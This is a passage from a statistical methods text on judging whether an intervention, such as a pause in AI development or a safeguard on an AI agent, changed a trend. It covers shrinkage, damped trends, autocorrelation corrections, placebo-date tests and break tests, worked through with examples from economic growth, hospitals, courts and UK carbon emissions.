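The correlations across decades give some indication of which cause matters most for countries. If each country had its own fixed growth rate plus independent shocks, growth in the 1960s would predict growth in the 1990s as well as it predicts growth in the 1970s. But the average correlation falls from about 0.33 for adjacent decades to less than 0.1 for decades with two others between them. The comparisons cover somewhat different sets of countries, but a fall this large suggests that the underlying rates shift. Most AI metrics have too short a history for the same check.

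### Shrinking towards a reference class

An analyst can combine the old rate with the average. The best linear forecast, μ + ρ(g₁ − μ), moves the old rate, g₁, towards the mean, μ. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When a series is too short to give a reliable mean, the analyst can take μ from a reference class, a set of comparable series or periods.

Easterly and colleagues derive a version of this for countries. In their simplest model, each country has a stable growth rate of its own plus independent shocks, and the best forecast is a weighted average of the country's past growth and the growth of all the others. With n past periods of data, the weight on the country's own record is:

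weight = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With one past period, the weight is ρ, as before. If ρ is one third, one decade gets a weight of one third, but three decades together get 0.6. For the capability index, suppose the reference class averages 15 points a year and ρ is again one third. If the index has risen by 25 points in its only year on record, the baseline should be about 18. If it has averaged 25 points a year over three years, the baseline should be 21, because a fast average over three years is less likely to be luck than one fast year.

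Choosing a reference class takes judgement. For a capability index, it could be earlier years of the same index, other AI benchmarks, or other technologies at a similar stage. In the earlier example, where ρ was 0.2 and the old rate 25, a reference class that averages 15 gives a baseline of 17, and one that averages 10 gives a baseline of 13. Shrinkage therefore removes a false slowdown of 8 points in the first case and 12 in the second. Analysts should report results for more than one reasonable class.

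Pritchett and Summers tried several such variations for China. They allowed persistence to depend on country size, because some people argue that so large a country should not be compared with small ones. Growth was less persistent in larger countries, and predicted growth for China was between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent a year. They also estimated persistence separately for countries with above-average and below-average growth. Fast growth was more persistent than slow growth, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.07, and using the higher figure raised the prediction for China to about 5 per cent. Every prediction was far below the 9.7 per cent of the preceding decade, so in this case shrinking the past rate toward the average mattered much more than the details of how it was done.

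### Straight trends against damped ones

Business forecasters deal with the same problem by damping trends, which means reducing the slope a little more with each step into the future. If the latest level is L and the latest slope is b, the damped forecast h periods ahead is:

forecast = L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)b

The damping parameter φ is usually between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at 0 it stays at the latest level. In the invented safeguard example, violations had reached 30 and were falling by 2 a month. With φ at 0.8, the damped baseline for the next three months is 28.4, 27.1 and 26.1, and it eventually levels off at 22 instead of reaching zero. The actual counts averaged 23, so the safeguard's estimated effect rises from 3 fewer violations a month to 4.2. For a metric that is rising, such as a capability index, damping lowers the baseline, so a pause looks less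 effective.

McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret φ as a direct measure of a trend's persistence. In their model, the current trend continues into each new period with probability φ and otherwise ends abruptly. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives the average length of a trend as φ/(1 − φ) periods. That is nine periods if φ is 0.9 but only one if φ is 0.5, and he thinks it would be foolish to project any trend in the second case. A trend with a 90 per cent chance of continuing each month has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year, so a trend that looks reliable from month to month can still be a poor baseline for a year-long evaluation.

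Much of the evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which the organisers hold back the most recent observations of many series and compare them with entrants' forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damped and straight trends on 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics, from one of the first competitions. The average error was 16.2 per cent with damping and 18.1 per cent without. The difference was small one period ahead, with errors of 8.3 per cent with damping and 8.7 per cent without, but grew by eighteen periods ahead, when the errors were 21.7 and 24.8 per cent.

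That is a real but modest improvement. The median errors were closer, at 8.4 and 8.8 per cent, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very large misses. Other technical choices can matter more. An earlier test of the straight trend on the same data had an average error of 22.9 per cent, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced it to 18.1 per cent by choosing better starting values.

Later competitions also support damping. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted their method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition and estimated φ from the data. The method damped the trend in 84 per cent of the series with one set of starting values and 70 per cent with another. Castle and colleagues, who entered the 100,000-series M4 competition, put damping trends and growth rates first in their list of forecasting principles. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail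 forecasting, also warns that constant trends make longer-range forecasts too high.

The method that won M3 was even simpler than a damped trend. It fits a straight line to the data and projects half of its slope. Castle and colleagues call the choice of one half arbitrary, but the algebra at the start of this discussion may explain why it does well. With w at 0.5, the expected squared error is σ²(1.25 − ρ), so going halfway to the mean beats the old rate when ρ is below 0.75 and beats the mean when ρ is above 0.25. The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for a standard deviation of 5 points a year.

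| Correlation between rates (ρ) | Old rate | Halfway to the mean | Mean | Best linear forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Unless the correlation is negative, going halfway is never far from the best result, so it is useful when an analyst has little idea what ρ is. Unlike the table, the competition methods shrink the slope towards zero rather than towards the average of a reference class. That may be reasonable for the sales of a single product, but for a capability index that has long risen by 15 points a year, it would mean treating no progress as normal.

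### Where rates do persist

Some trends do continue, and damping them is a mistake. In the 1985 tests, most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The method damped only about 20 per cent of them and was about as accurate as a straight line. In the M3 results, the fitted method kept an undamped trend in 29 to 43 per cent of yearly series, but in only 5 to 21 per cent of monthly ones, depending on the starting values. One plausible reason is that yearly figures average out much of the noise that makes monthly trends look erratic.

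Too much damping can also make forecasts less accurate. One commercial system in the 1985 comparison damped every trend. According to Gardner and McKenzie, its forecasts were well below the actual figures for strongly trending series, and some of its errors were extremely large. An evaluator who did the same with a capability index that would have kept rising without a pause would set the baseline too low, and could conclude that an effective pause had achieved nothing.

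Gardner also objects to shrinking a recent trend towards a series' own long-term trend. He knows of no evidence that it helps, and points out that every lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure. When a product's sales stop growing, for example, shrinking towards the old growth rate makes the forecast too high. This is a serious objection to using the long-run average as a baseline, but it applies mainly when the drift shifts. If the drift is stable and the shocks are independent, a recent departure is just noise, and the long-run average is the right forecast.

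Denmark is an example of a trend that lasted. Its income per person grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate for 94 years gives $23,212 in 2010, at 1990 prices, and the actual figure was $23,513. But Pritchett and Summers point out that 1.9 per cent is close to the average for all countries, so a forecast that assumed regression to the mean would have been nearly the same. Denmark is also an example chosen partly with hindsight, since the countries that are rich today are the ones whose growth lasted. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but its growth did not last.

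Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana were at or near the top of the growth rankings in both 1960–73 and 1974–88. Without these five, the already low correlation between countries' growth rates in the two periods falls by half. Projecting early growth forward would have worked well for them but failed for most other countries.

Easterly and colleagues suggest that growth might last in such cases because a country whose income is far below what its policies could support can grow quickly for a long time while it catches up. As the gap closes, chance plays a larger part, and eventually a good period is more likely to be followed by a poor one. Regional data fit this idea to some extent. In Indonesia, which had recently been through the oil price rise of 1973–74, the provinces that grew fastest in 1975–79 also tended to grow fastest in 1979–84. In China and Colombia, the fastest-growing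 provinces in one period tended to be among the slower ones in the next.

An analyst who wants to project an unusually fast AI trend needs a similar explanation. If the trend depends on rapid growth in computing power, for example, the analyst should check whether enough new data centres were due to open during the period under evaluation to keep that growth going.

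## How wide is the margin of error around a projected trend?

Even if the old trend would have continued without the intervention, the metric would not have landed exactly on the projected line, so an analyst needs to know how far from the line chance alone could have moved it. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Analysts generally call an effect statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5 per cent of the time.

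This calculation goes wrong when neighbouring months resemble each other. If an AI agent gets unusually risky work in March, some of that work will probably continue into April, and violations will be above the trend in both months. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, use a simple model of this residual autocorrelation:

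εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here εₜ is the deviation from the trend in month t, and wₜ is a new random shock. ρ now stands for the correlation between one deviation and the next, not between rates of change. If ρ is 0.5, a month with 8 violations above the trend will on average be followed by a month with 4 above it, and then one with 2.

### Why 24 months can be worth eight

The effect of autocorrelation is easiest to see for an average. If n observations are independent and each has variance s², their average has variance s²/n. With autocorrelation, each observation also overlaps with its neighbours on both sides, which adds 2ρ, with those two months away, which adds 2ρ², and so on. For a long series, this gives:

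variance of the average = (s²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (s²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The series therefore contains only as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent observations:

effective sample size = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive months (ρ) is 0.5, 24 months of data carry as much information as 8 independent months. Suppose a company expects 30 violations per 1,000 sessions, the monthly count has a standard deviation of 6, and the average over the 24 months after a new safeguard is 27. If the months were independent, the standard error would be 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap of 3 or more in either direction about one time in 70. With the correlation, the standard error is 2.1, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in six.

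If an analyst ignores an autocorrelation of 0.5 in a long series and tests an average at the 5 per cent level, a useless safeguard will appear to have an effect about 26 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate is different for tests of a change in level or slope, but it is also above 5 per cent.

Weak correlation helps here, although it was a problem in the discussion of growth rates. If deviations from the trend are unrelated to one another, each month adds new information about where the line lies, so the margin of error is narrow. But even a precise estimate of the old rate is a poor baseline if that rate does not last.

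### Tests and corrections

The most common check for autocorrelation is the Durbin-Watson test, which compares each residual (the gap between an observation and the fitted line) with the one before it:

DW = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ² ≈ 2(1 − r)

Here eₜ is the residual in month t and r is the estimated correlation between successive residuals. The statistic runs from 0 to 4. A value near 2 suggests no autocorrelation, and a value near 0 suggests strong positive autocorrelation. The test is inconclusive for some values in between.

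One way to correct for autocorrelation is the Newey-West method, which keeps the line from ordinary regression and recalculates only the standard errors. The recalculation accounts for estimated correlations between residuals one month apart, two months apart and so on, with less weight on longer gaps.

The Prais-Winsten method estimates ρ from the residuals, then subtracts ρ times the previous month's value from each observation, which leaves mostly new shocks. It then refits the line and repeats these steps until the estimate of ρ barely changes.

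Both methods depend on residuals from a line the analyst fitted to the same data. In a short series, the line follows some of the random runs above or below the true trend, so the residuals look less correlated than the true deviations. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces this problem by accounting for how many quantities the analyst estimated to fit the line. Analysts can add the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the margin further when data are scarce.

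Turner and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true effect. They generated 10,000 series for each of 800 combinations of length, autocorrelation and effect size. The series had between 6 and 100 points, with the intervention in the middle, and autocorrelation ranged from 0 to 0.8.

On average, every method estimated the effect correctly in simulations where the old trend continued, which may not happen in practice. The margins of error were much less reliable. All the methods underestimated autocorrelation in short series, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals usually contained the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time. Longer series helped most methods, but they made ordinary regression less reliable whenever there was autocorrelation. With autocorrelation, only REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment reached 95 per cent, and only in series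 of more than about 30 points. Its intervals were sometimes so wide that it missed real effects.

The Durbin-Watson test also performed poorly. With 48 points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, both typical of published studies, it detected the autocorrelation in 7 per cent of simulations, wrongly indicated none in 63 per cent and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected an autocorrelation of 0.8 in only 26 per cent of simulations. Turner and colleagues therefore advise against using the test to decide whether to correct for autocorrelation. They recommend at least 24 points, with REML as the default method. For series of about 12 points or fewer, they recommend ordinary regression because the corrections do even worse there.

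The choice of method can change the conclusion of a real study. Turner and colleagues reanalysed data from a hospital that began cleaning rooms with dilute bleach to reduce *C. difficile*, a serious gut infection. The data covered 10 months before the change and 24 months after. In the next table, the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

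| Method | Immediate change in infections per 1,000 patient-days | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | −0.44 | −0.71 to −0.17 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary regression | −0.44 | −0.76 to −0.13 | 0.008 |
| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 | −0.75 to −0.09 | 0.014 |
| REML | −0.37 | −0.72 to −0.01 | 0.044 |
| REML with Satterthwaite adjustment | −0.37 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 0.095 |

The Durbin-Watson statistic was 1.86, which indicates no autocorrelation, so an analyst who relied on it would have used ordinary regression and reported a clear effect. REML estimated the autocorrelation at 0.23, and after adjusting for it, the effect was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Newey-West gave the narrowest interval, even though it is meant to guard against overconfidence. Readers can rarely check such results themselves. In an earlier review, Turner's team found that studies stated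 the size of the autocorrelation for only 3 of 230 published series.

### Shocks with longer memories

Turner and colleagues simulated deviations that depend directly only on the month before, but real shocks can last longer. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan assigned imaginary laws to American states at random and estimated their effects on women's wages by comparing states with and without them. About 5 per cent of these laws should have shown a statistically significant "effect" by chance, but up to 45 per cent did when conventional standard errors were used.

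Karlsson (2017), in *Casuality and Programme Evaluation*, reports correlations in these wage data of 0.51 for values one year apart, 0.44 for two years and 0.33 for three. Under the simple model, a correlation of 0.51 at one year would fall to 0.26 at two years and 0.13 at three, so an analyst who used that model would greatly underestimate how long the shocks lasted.

Bertrand and colleagues tested a correction that reduces the whole series to one period before the law and one after it, which works well even with few states. It doesn't work when the analyst has only one metric, because one value before and one after leave no way to estimate the margin of error.

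In *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, Linden (2026) tested the Newey-West and Prais-Winsten methods on simulated data in which each deviation from the trend depended on the previous two or three. Each data set had one treated series and four comparison series, covering 10 to 100 periods, and Linden generated 2,000 data sets per scenario. In the most persistent scenario with two lags, successive deviations have a correlation of nearly 0.9. An average estimated from 100 such periods is only about as precise as one estimated from five independent periods.

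In that scenario, Newey-West produced a false finding of a change in slope about 22 per cent of the time in short series and about 50 per cent of the time with 100 periods. With three lags, the error rate reached 57 per cent. Collecting more data would therefore have made a false conclusion more likely.

Prais-Winsten had false-positive rates of about 5 per cent with two lags and 10 to 13 per cent with three. The two-lag figure may be slightly too low, since in the persistent scenario the confidence intervals missed the true effect nearly 10 per cent of the time. Prais-Winsten also missed many real effects. In the persistent scenario with three lags, it detected a 25 per cent increase in the slope only about 60 per cent of the time, even with 100 periods. Newey-West detected more real effects, but this is little advantage because it also found an effect in half of the cases where there was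 none.

### When shocks never fade

All of these methods assume that the metric eventually returns to its line. A capability metric may not. If researchers discover a better way to train AI models, a capability index may jump, and later progress will start from the higher level. A random walk with drift describes a metric of this kind:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The metric rises by μ in an average period, and nₜ is an independent shock with variance σ² that stays in the series for good. To project h periods ahead, an analyst takes the latest value and adds h times μ̂, the average of the last m changes. The projection can miss for two reasons:

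error = sum of the next h shocks + h(μ − μ̂)

The next h shocks have a combined variance of σ²h. The estimate μ̂ contains the average of m past shocks, so its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying the estimate by h multiplies that variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

forecast variance = σ²(h + h²/m)

Suppose a capability index has risen by an average of 15 points a year over five years, and the yearly rises have a standard deviation of 5. For a projection two years ahead, future shocks add 25 × 2 = 50 to the variance, and uncertainty about the average yearly rise adds 25 × 4/5 = 20. The standard error is the square root of 70, or 8.4 points. Because the analyst also has to estimate the standard deviation from only five changes, the 95 per cent margin is 2.78 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96.

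| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the uncertain drift | Standard error | 95% margin | Gap if a pause cuts progress from 15 to 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 5.5 | ±15 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 8.4 | ±23 | 10 |
| 5 | 125 | 125 | 15.8 | ±44 | 25 |
| 10 | 250 | 500 | 27.4 | ±76 | 50 |

A pause that slows progress by a third would never produce a statistically significant gap. The gap would grow by 5 points a year, but the margin of error would eventually grow by about 6 points a year because the error in the estimated pre-pause drift also accumulates. Even a pause that stopped all progress would leave the index only 15 points below the projection after one year, which is just inside the margin.

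Measuring more often over the same period does not improve the estimate of the drift, because the average of the past changes depends only on the first and last values. With sixty monthly changes instead of five yearly ones, the standard error for a projection one year ahead is still 5.5. Monthly data do give a better estimate of σ, which reduces the margin from 15 to about 11 points. Estimating the drift more precisely requires a longer history, which helps only if the drift was the same in the earlier years.

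### Error bands for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of cost, so the drift is a percentage rate. For each of many past dates, they fitted the random walk to the six years of data before it and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

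The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, so the margin should have been about 1.4 times as wide. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years came in runs, whereas the formula assumes independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that each year's change included 0.63 of the previous year's shock, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. The predicted errors then matched the actual ones well at almost every forecast length.

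This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated the value separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small. Each series is too short to give a reliable estimate on its own, but 0.63 may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as shifts in the underlying rate.

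The data also gave some support to using long histories. Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes they used from 4 to 16, as one would expect if each technology improved at a stable rate. By this measure, the costs of technologies follow steadier trends than the incomes of countries. But Farmer and Lafond had narrowed 66 technologies to 53 by dropping those without a significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so the test probably makes trends look more dependable than they were. Even the remaining technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years ahead.

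Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. The yearly change in the logarithm of cost averaged −0.10 for solar panels, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For DNA sequencing, the average was −0.84 and the standard deviation was 0.83. If AI metrics follow the same pattern, the fastest trends should have wide margins of error.

Using a different predictor might not narrow the margin of error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two such baselines therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

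### Simulating what might have happened

Formulas for the margin of error become awkward when a model includes autocorrelation, seasonality and uncertain parameters at once. *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (Miratrix, 2020) proposes generating thousands of paths that the metric might have taken without the intervention, then checking whether the actual path looks unusual among them.

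The analyst fits a trend to the data from before the intervention, using a model in which each month's value also depends on the previous month's. A computer then simulates many paths the trend could have taken. For each path, it draws a plausible set of parameters, based on how uncertain the fitted ones are. It starts from the last value before the intervention, predicts the next month and adds a random shock. It predicts the following month from this simulated value, not the observed one, because the observed value may already include an effect of the intervention. The margin of error is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the paths.

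Miratrix applied this method to Mecklenburg County in North Carolina, which had changed how its courts assess people awaiting trial. The share of cases in which a court set bail or ordered detention was already falling slowly before the reform. The estimated dependence of each month's share on the previous month's was small and not statistically significant, but Miratrix kept it in the model because there may have been too little data to detect it. Over the 18 months after the reform, courts set bail or ordered detention in an average of 52 per cent of cases. In 10,000 simulated continuations of the pre-reform trend, that average was mostly between 55 and 64 per cent, with a mean of 59. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 7 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 12.

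If enough months are checked separately, some will fall outside the margin by chance, while a small but lasting effect may not push any single month outside it. Comparing 18-month averages avoids these problems. The result still depends on which months are averaged, so Miratrix recommends choosing the period in advance. For months 6 to 18, the estimated reduction is between 5 and 15 points.

The monthly figures also raise doubts about the cause. They were compatible with the old trend for the first four months after the reform and clearly departed from it only in months five and six. The county had continued to train court staff, which could explain the delay. The old decline might have brought the rate down to the same level anyway by about two years after the reform.

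Miratrix names three sources of uncertainty: the estimated parameters, the natural variation from month to month, and the choice of model. The simulation covers only the first two. All 10,000 paths continue the same slow decline with random departures from it, so the range of 3 to 12 points does not account for the possibility that the courts would have changed course without the reform.

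## How can a trend baseline be tested before it is relied on?

Every margin of error discussed so far assumes that the old trend would have continued without the intervention. An evaluator can find out how often similar projections have failed in the past, and how large a failure would overturn the result. Most of these tests need only data from before the intervention, so the evaluator can run them before looking at what happened next. No test of earlier data can prove that the trend would have continued, and only a randomised experiment comes close to checking this directly.

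### Estimating persistence

A sensible place to start is whether past rates predict later ones. The evaluator collects comparable series in which nobody intervened, such as other capability benchmarks or the violation counts of a company's other agents. Each series supplies one earlier rate and one later rate, measured over periods about as long as the planned evaluation. The evaluator then fits a line through these pairs:

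later rate = a + b × earlier rate + error

As with the growth of countries, the old rate is a better forecast than the average only if b is above 0.5. The fitted line also gives a baseline. If a is 9 and b is 0.4, the baseline for an index that has been rising by 25 points a year is a rise of 9 + 0.4 × 25, or 19 points a year.

Including series with interventions would distort b. If companies tend to add safeguards when violations are rising quickly, and the safeguards work, fast increases would be followed by slower ones or by falls. Trends would then look less persistent than they are when nobody intervenes.

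The estimate also needs many series. A correlation of 0.5 estimated from ten independent series has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to tell which side of the threshold the true value is on. With 100 series the interval is still 0.34 to 0.63. AI benchmarks are not independent, because developers test the same models on many of them and one strong new model raises all the scores. Thirty benchmarks may therefore contain much less information than thirty independent series.

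An evaluator with only one series can estimate the correlation between each year's rate and the next, but in a short series this estimate is too low on average. If ρ is the true correlation and n is the number of rates, the bias is approximately:

bias = −(1 + 3ρ)/n

With a true correlation of 0.5 and eight yearly rates, the bias is −2.5/8, or about −0.31, so the average estimate would be about 0.19. The bias arises because the evaluator has to measure each rate against the average of the same eight rates. Deviations from that average add up to zero, so a run of high rates makes the others look low, which hides some of the persistence. Even if the rates were unrelated, the average estimate would be about −0.13.

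An evaluator who took 0.19 at face value would shrink the old rate too far towards the mean. Solving the formula for ρ gives a correction:

corrected estimate = (n × estimate + 1)/(n − 3)

This correction turns 0.19 back into 0.5, but it also multiplies the random error by 8/5. The standard error rises from about 0.3 to about 0.5, which makes the corrected estimate nearly useless. Eight rates from one series are too few to determine whether its trend persists.

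### Placebo dates

A more direct test is to run the whole analysis at placebo dates, when nobody intervened. At each date, the evaluator fits the baseline using only the data available at the time, projects it as far ahead as the real evaluation will go, and records the gap between the projection and what happened. Each gap is a false effect. Forecasters call this walk-forward testing when the dates move forward through the series.

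A placebo test should use only data that was available at the placebo date. If a benchmark index has since been recalculated, the evaluator should use the scores as they stood then. The same rule applies to the choice of model. An evaluator who picks a logarithmic scale because it fits the complete record has used later data, and the test errors will be too small.

Suppose a capability index rises by 12, 18, 15, 9, 16, 20, 13 and 17 points in the eight successive years before a pause in AI development. An evaluator can compare two baselines at the end of each year from the third to the seventh. One projects the latest yearly rise, and the other projects the average of all the rises so far.

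| Placebo date | Next year's rise | Gap from the latest rise | Gap from the average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 3 | 9 | −6 | −6 |
| End of year 4 | 16 | +7 | +2.5 |
| End of year 5 | 20 | +4 | +6 |
| End of year 6 | 13 | −7 | −2 |
| End of year 7 | 17 | +4 | +2.3 |
| Average size of gap | | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average is the better baseline here. A baseline of no progress would have missed by 15 points on average. If a complicated model is no more accurate than these simple alternatives at placebo dates, there is no reason to use it at the real intervention date.

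Now suppose the index rises by 11 points in the first year of the pause. That is 6 points below the latest rise and 4 below the average. Before crediting the pause, the evaluator should ask how often gaps of that size appeared without one:

p = (1 + number of placebo gaps at least as large)/(1 + number of placebo dates)

Three of the five placebo gaps were at least 6 points in either direction when measured against the latest rise, so p is 4/6, or 0.67. Two of the five were at least 4 points when measured against the average, so p is 0.5. Neither result suggests that the pause had an effect.

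Under this formula, an evaluator needs at least 19 placebo dates to reach a p-value of 0.05. If the pause did nothing, the gap at the real date is as likely as any other to be the largest. With 19 placebo dates there are 20 gaps, so the real one is the largest by chance one time in 20. With five placebo dates, p can never be below 1/6, however large the real gap is.

Testing 19 dates requires a long record. If an evaluator of the invented safeguard uses six months of data for the first line and then tests 19 separate three-month windows, the record has to cover 63 months. Starting a new window every month reduces this to 27 months, but neighbouring windows then share two of their three months. Their gaps will therefore be similar, and 19 overlapping windows will contain much less information than 19 separate ones.

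Placebo dates can also show whether the margins of error are the right width. About 95 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals should contain the actual value. With 20 independent dates, four or more misses would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if the intervals were the right width, so an evaluator who finds four should widen them. Farmer and Lafond ran a large-scale test of this kind with forecasts for 53 technologies.

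The evaluator should favour placebo dates that resemble the real intervention date, such as the ends of unusually fast years or months with unusually many violations. Randomly chosen dates cannot reveal regression to the mean, because the false effects it causes cancel out on average.

A test of the baseline is also more informative if the record includes some disruption. The World Bank blog post *An Adversarial or “Long and Squiggly” Test*, which is about choosing comparison groups, argues that a straight line is easy to mimic, so two series are a more convincing match if they moved together through sudden rises and falls. Similarly, accurate forecasts are weaker evidence for a baseline if the metric was moving in a straight line the whole time.

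### The UK carbon price

In April 2013 the UK introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity generation, meant to make coal unprofitable. *Placebo-in-time and falsification*, a worked example in the documentation for the statistical software package CausalPy, estimates the effect on carbon dioxide emissions. It fits a flexible trend to emissions from 1990 to 2012, projects it to 2018, and adds up the yearly gaps between projected and actual emissions, in millions of tonnes. It then repeats the analysis at three placebo dates.

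| Source of emissions | Gap after 2013 | Placebo 1998 | Placebo 2003 | Placebo 2008 | Probability that the real gap is outside the placebo range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | −416 | +206 | +30 | −159 | 0.865 |
| Gas | +193 | −54 | +4 | +26 | 0.988 |
| All sources | −46 | +286 | +19 | −261 | 0.098 |

For coal, the model's margin of error comfortably excluded zero. But the model also showed clear effects for three placebo policies that did not exist, with even the smallest gap nearly three standard deviations from zero. Using a threshold of 0.95, CausalPy classifies the effect on coal as "not supported". It calculates that the design could reliably detect only a reduction of at least about 600 million tonnes over the six years, or 100 million a year. Coal emitted 138 million tonnes in 1999.

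The placebo gaps for coal also fall steadily, from +206 to +30 to −159. A straight line through them reaches about −340 by 2013, not far from the −416 that followed the tax. The calculation behind the 0.865 assumes the gaps follow no pattern, though three points are too few to establish one.

Some of these gaps are poor comparisons. The 1998 projection was likely to be less accurate than the real one because it used only eight years of data instead of 23. The software also printed warnings about unreliable calculations for some of the fits. The 2008 date has another problem, which is that there was a real intervention that year. Hendry (2018), in *First-in, first-out*, modelled about 150 years of UK emissions and singled out the Climate Change Act of 2008 among the policies that had reduced them. A severe recession also began that year. Part of the −159 may therefore be a real effect, which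 would make the placebo range too wide. Leaving 2008 out would make the fall after 2013 look more unusual, but would leave only two dates to compare it with.

CausalPy argues that the results for gas strengthen the case, since power stations that stopped burning coal would have burned more gas. That is reasonable evidence about the mechanism, but the 0.988 depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of placebo gaps, and three placebo gaps are too few to confirm it. If the evaluator simply ranks the gaps, the real one is the largest of four for both coal and gas, so p is 0.25 for each.

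The result for all sources is even less informative. CausalPy takes the small gap (−46) as a sign that gas replaced much of the coal. But the changes in coal and gas add up to −223, and the placebo gaps for all sources were so large that the test would have missed even a fall of that size. The difference between −223 and −46 could come from oil and other sources, or from inconsistencies among the three projections, which were fitted separately.

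### Breaks at unknown dates

Placebo tests measure how badly a baseline can fail. Break tests check whether and when the trend has already shifted, which helps in choosing a pre-period that does not span an old break.

For a metric whose shocks never fade, a change in trend is a change in the average of its monthly rises or falls. If there are n monthly changes and the candidate break comes after the first k, the test statistic is:

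W(k) = (average change after k − average change before k)² / [σ²(1/k + 1/(n − k))]

Here σ² is the variance of the monthly changes, which this version assumes are independent. For a single date chosen in advance, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if W is above 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. But an analyst who doesn't know the date tries every candidate date and keeps the largest W. In a long series with no break, the largest W exceeds 3.84 about 40 per cent of the time.

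The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds for this search in 1993. If the search covers the middle 70 per cent of the series, the largest W must exceed about 8.7, so the two averages have to differ by 2.9 standard errors instead of 2. A search like Friedman's for the year when progress sped up needs this kind of correction before anyone can call the best-fitting break significant.

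Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the method to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared errors. It then tests whether adding one more break improves the fit by more than a search would achieve by chance. It also gives a confidence interval for each date, which helps an evaluator judge whether a slowdown started before or after a pause.

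A break test can easily miss a real shift. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year for ten years and by 10 points a year for the next ten, with a standard deviation of 5 in each year's rise. The two averages differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which is usually not enough to establish a break if the test also searched for its date. Residual autocorrelation causes the opposite error, because a long run of good months can look like a new trend. The test should therefore use standard errors that allow for autocorrelation.

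The search also has to leave out both ends of the series, because an average of two or three changes is too noisy. With 40 months of data, it cannot place a break in the first or last six months. The test is therefore least able to detect a change in trend shortly before the intervention, the kind that would distort the baseline most.

### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

In studies with a comparison group, researchers usually test whether the two groups were on different trends before the intervention. If the difference is not statistically significant, they treat the earlier trends as parallel. An evaluator with a single metric might similarly test whether its slope was already changing, and assume the trend was straight if the test finds no significant change.

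Noisy data can hide a large difference in pre-intervention trends, so a test that finds no difference does not show that the trends were the same. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured this problem in simulations based on published economics papers. He found 70 papers that plotted such trends and had suitable data for 12 of them. For each of the 12, he calculated how steep a difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Differences that steep would often have biased the result by about as much as the whole effect the paper reported, and sometimes by more.

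Suppose, for example, that there is one estimate before the intervention and one after it, with equal margins of error, and the intervention does nothing. A steady difference in trends pushes both estimates away from zero by the same amount. If the test misses the difference half the time, the later estimate will falsely look like an effect half the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. More periods after the intervention make this worse because the bias grows. The difference is easier to detect with more periods before the intervention.

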